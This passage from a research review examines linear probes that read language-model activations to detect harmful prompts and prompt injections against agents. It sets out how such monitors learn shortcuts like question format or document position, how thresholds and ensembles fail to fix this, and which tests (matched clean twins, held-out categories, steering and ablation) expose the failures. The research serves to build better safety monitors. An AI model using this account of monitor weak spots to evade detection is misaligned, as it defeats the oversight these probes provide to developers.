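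Tsatsos found that probes trained on XSTest both flagged harmless prompts and missed harmful ones. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions with harmful ones containing the same alarming words. At the default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm, the base-model probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions from another source, but 29% to 42% of benign prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark that merely sound harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

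When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts. The study reports accuracy instead of AUROC, so the scores may still have ranked the texts correctly. In that case the failure would come from a poor threshold, which is easier to correct than a poor ranking.

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and questions. A threshold that is merely too high for the new texts would not cause this, so it is unlikely to fully explain the HarmBench results. The probes may also have treated harmful instructions as benign because the harmful training texts were mostly questions and the benign ones instructions.

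Developers can reset the threshold on recent traffic, but a low average false positive rate may then hide the probe's reliance on a shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds that flagged 1% of the normal documents in a new application. Their standard probe still caught 87% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, even though it relied partly on position and formatting. Most harmless documents at the same point in the conversation scored below the threshold. Such a detector may work well until attackers or ordinary users change the feature it relies on.

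### Why an ensemble inherits a shortcut

Training more probes on the same texts doesn't remove a shortcut, because using it helps every probe fit the labels. Suppose harmful training texts score 2 standard deviations higher than benign ones along a direction that detects harm, and 3 higher along a direction that detects a shortcut, such as question format. If the two directions are at right angles and activations vary equally and independently along them, the best probe for these texts gives the shortcut 1.5 times as much weight as harm.

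The table compares this probe with two orthogonal probes, one for harm and one for the shortcut. Each detector's threshold is set to flag 0.5% of benign texts that lack the shortcut.

| Detector | Harmful texts with the shortcut | Harmful texts without it | Benign texts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single probe for the training texts | 85% | 7% | 47% |
| Average of the two orthogonal probes | 83% | 12% | 32% |
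| Maximum rule with the two orthogonal probes | 67% | 21% | 58% |
| Harm probe alone | 28% | 28% | 0.5% |

The harm probe would rank last in a test on texts like the training ones (the first column), but it is the only detector whose recall doesn't depend on the shortcut and whose false-positive rate stays low.

The two orthogonal probes have a cosine similarity of 0 and an effective rank of 2, although only one of them detects harm. An orthogonality penalty might produce this pair, but it could equally produce two probes that each mix harm with the shortcut. Nothing in the training data identifies the better probe. Teney and colleagues needed labelled images from the new hospitals to make that choice in their tumour-detection study.

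Other ways of building ensembles have the same problem. Bootstrap samples all contain the shortcut, and larger samples only make the probes' weights on it more similar. Using probes at several layers may not avoid the problem either. Wang and colleagues compared the first, middle and last layers of three models. At each layer, the probes were at least 94% accurate on familiar data but detected only 23% to 46% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

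Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe averaged the scores of five linear probes trained from different random seeds, so it was a small ensemble. In applications seen during training, it flagged a median of 80% of harmless documents that matched an attack except for the missing injection. This is a weak test of ensembles, because probes that differ only by seed are usually very similar. Training the probes on datasets with different shortcuts would be more promising, because averaging would then dilute each shortcut while keeping the signal the probes share.

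### Testing with matched benign texts

The most direct test of whether a probe detects harm is to compare each harmful text with a benign one that is as similar as possible. For every attack that used their main template, Kale and Vishwanath made a "clean twin", which showed the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also made a look-alike, which replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. They then added examples like these to the training data. The table gives the median share of texts flagged at the default threshold across the six models.

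| Texts | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The improved probe also used a different training procedure, but that was not the main reason false alarms fell. A probe trained with the new procedure on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

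In new applications, however, the improved probe missed many more plain-text attacks at this threshold. But it was better than the standard probe at ranking these attacks above their clean counterparts, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. Much of the drop in detection therefore came from lower scores overall.

Matching removes only the differences researchers think of. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack templates they had not used for the training look-alikes, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. Rewriting can also introduce new differences. Maruyama and Pace tested their directions on the harmless prompts from Wang and colleagues' study. With the version that kept the original sentence structure, the untrained Olmo model's AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7, close to guessing. With the rephrased version, AUROC was again high early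 in training, because the harmless prompts now differed in style from the harmful ones.

An untrained model is therefore a useful control, since a probe that works on it cannot depend on a learned concept. A classifier given only the text is also a useful control. In Tsatsos's study, the best such classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On OR-Bench the gap was narrower, with 0.640 for the text classifier and 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. A probe that clearly beats this baseline has learned more than common words and spellings, but it may still respond to tone or phrasing that the baseline can't detect.

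### Testing on new kinds of harm

Researchers can also leave a kind of harm out of training and test the probe on it. Tsatsos did this within XSTest by holding out one type of harmless prompt at a time, together with its harmful counterpart. The AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 come from this test, so the probes were not just matching alarming words to the labels those words had in training.

Llorente-Saguer's directions also transferred to unfamiliar benchmarks. Across the 12 models, they separated HarmBench's harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones with a mean AUROC of 0.979. This is good evidence that the directions don't rely on the narrowest shortcuts. But the two sets of prompts came from different benchmarks, and differences in style may have made them easier to separate than XSTest's own pairs.

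Testing a probe on new categories from the same dataset is a weak test, because a probe trained on violence can still detect fraud by relying on the dataset's usual phrasing. Changing the source as well as the category avoids this problem but makes a failure harder to interpret. The probe may have relied on a shortcut, its threshold may no longer suit the texts, or the new category may have a different direction. In Olmo, for example, a probe for violence might miss privacy violations even if it detected violence perfectly. Reporting AUROC alongside the share of texts flagged at the original threshold helps to identify threshold problems, and matched benign texts for the new category would help to check the other two explanations.

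### Intervening on the direction

Testing a probe on texts alone cannot show that the model uses the direction the probe reads. To show that, researchers have to steer along the direction or remove it while the model is running, and observe the model's answers. Llorente-Saguer's removal experiment did not test this, because it changed stored activations and measured only whether new probes could still detect harm.

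Maruyama and Pace steered the finished Olmo chat model along harm directions from different stages of training. Without steering, the model refused about 32% of a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts. Adding directions from the later stages raised refusals, in some cases to nearly 100%, while subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. Directions from the earliest stages had separated harmful from benign prompts well on familiar data, but steering with them mostly made the answers incoherent. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean a direction can control behaviour.

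A strong push along the later directions can trigger refusals. As with the steering in the 55-category study, this doesn't show that the model normally uses those directions to recognise harm, since the push may act through the separate refusal signal. Refusal is also an incomplete measure of recognition, because an abliterated model can comply with a harmful request even though its activations still distinguish the request from harmless ones.

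A better outcome to measure is the model's own judgement of whether a prompt is harmful. The models in Wang and colleagues' study identified harmful prompts almost perfectly when asked, so removing a direction they use to do this should reduce their accuracy. A clear drop would be evidence that the model uses the direction, if removing random directions, or directions from shuffled labels, had a much smaller effect. If accuracy did not drop, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in other directions or restore it at later layers. The 55-category study does not answer this question because it measured the safety of the model's answers, not the model's judgement of the prompts.

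For an ensemble, researchers would have to remove every dimension that the probes use. With 128 probes that can mean 128 dimensions, and removing so many could make the model less accurate on any subject. As a control, researchers should remove the same number of directions found by probes trained on shuffled labels. They should also check that the model still answers unrelated questions correctly, and repeat the test with only the best single probe's direction. If removing that one direction reduces the model's accuracy as much as removing all 128 dimensions, the other probes add no evidence that the ensemble captures more of what the model uses than the best probe does.
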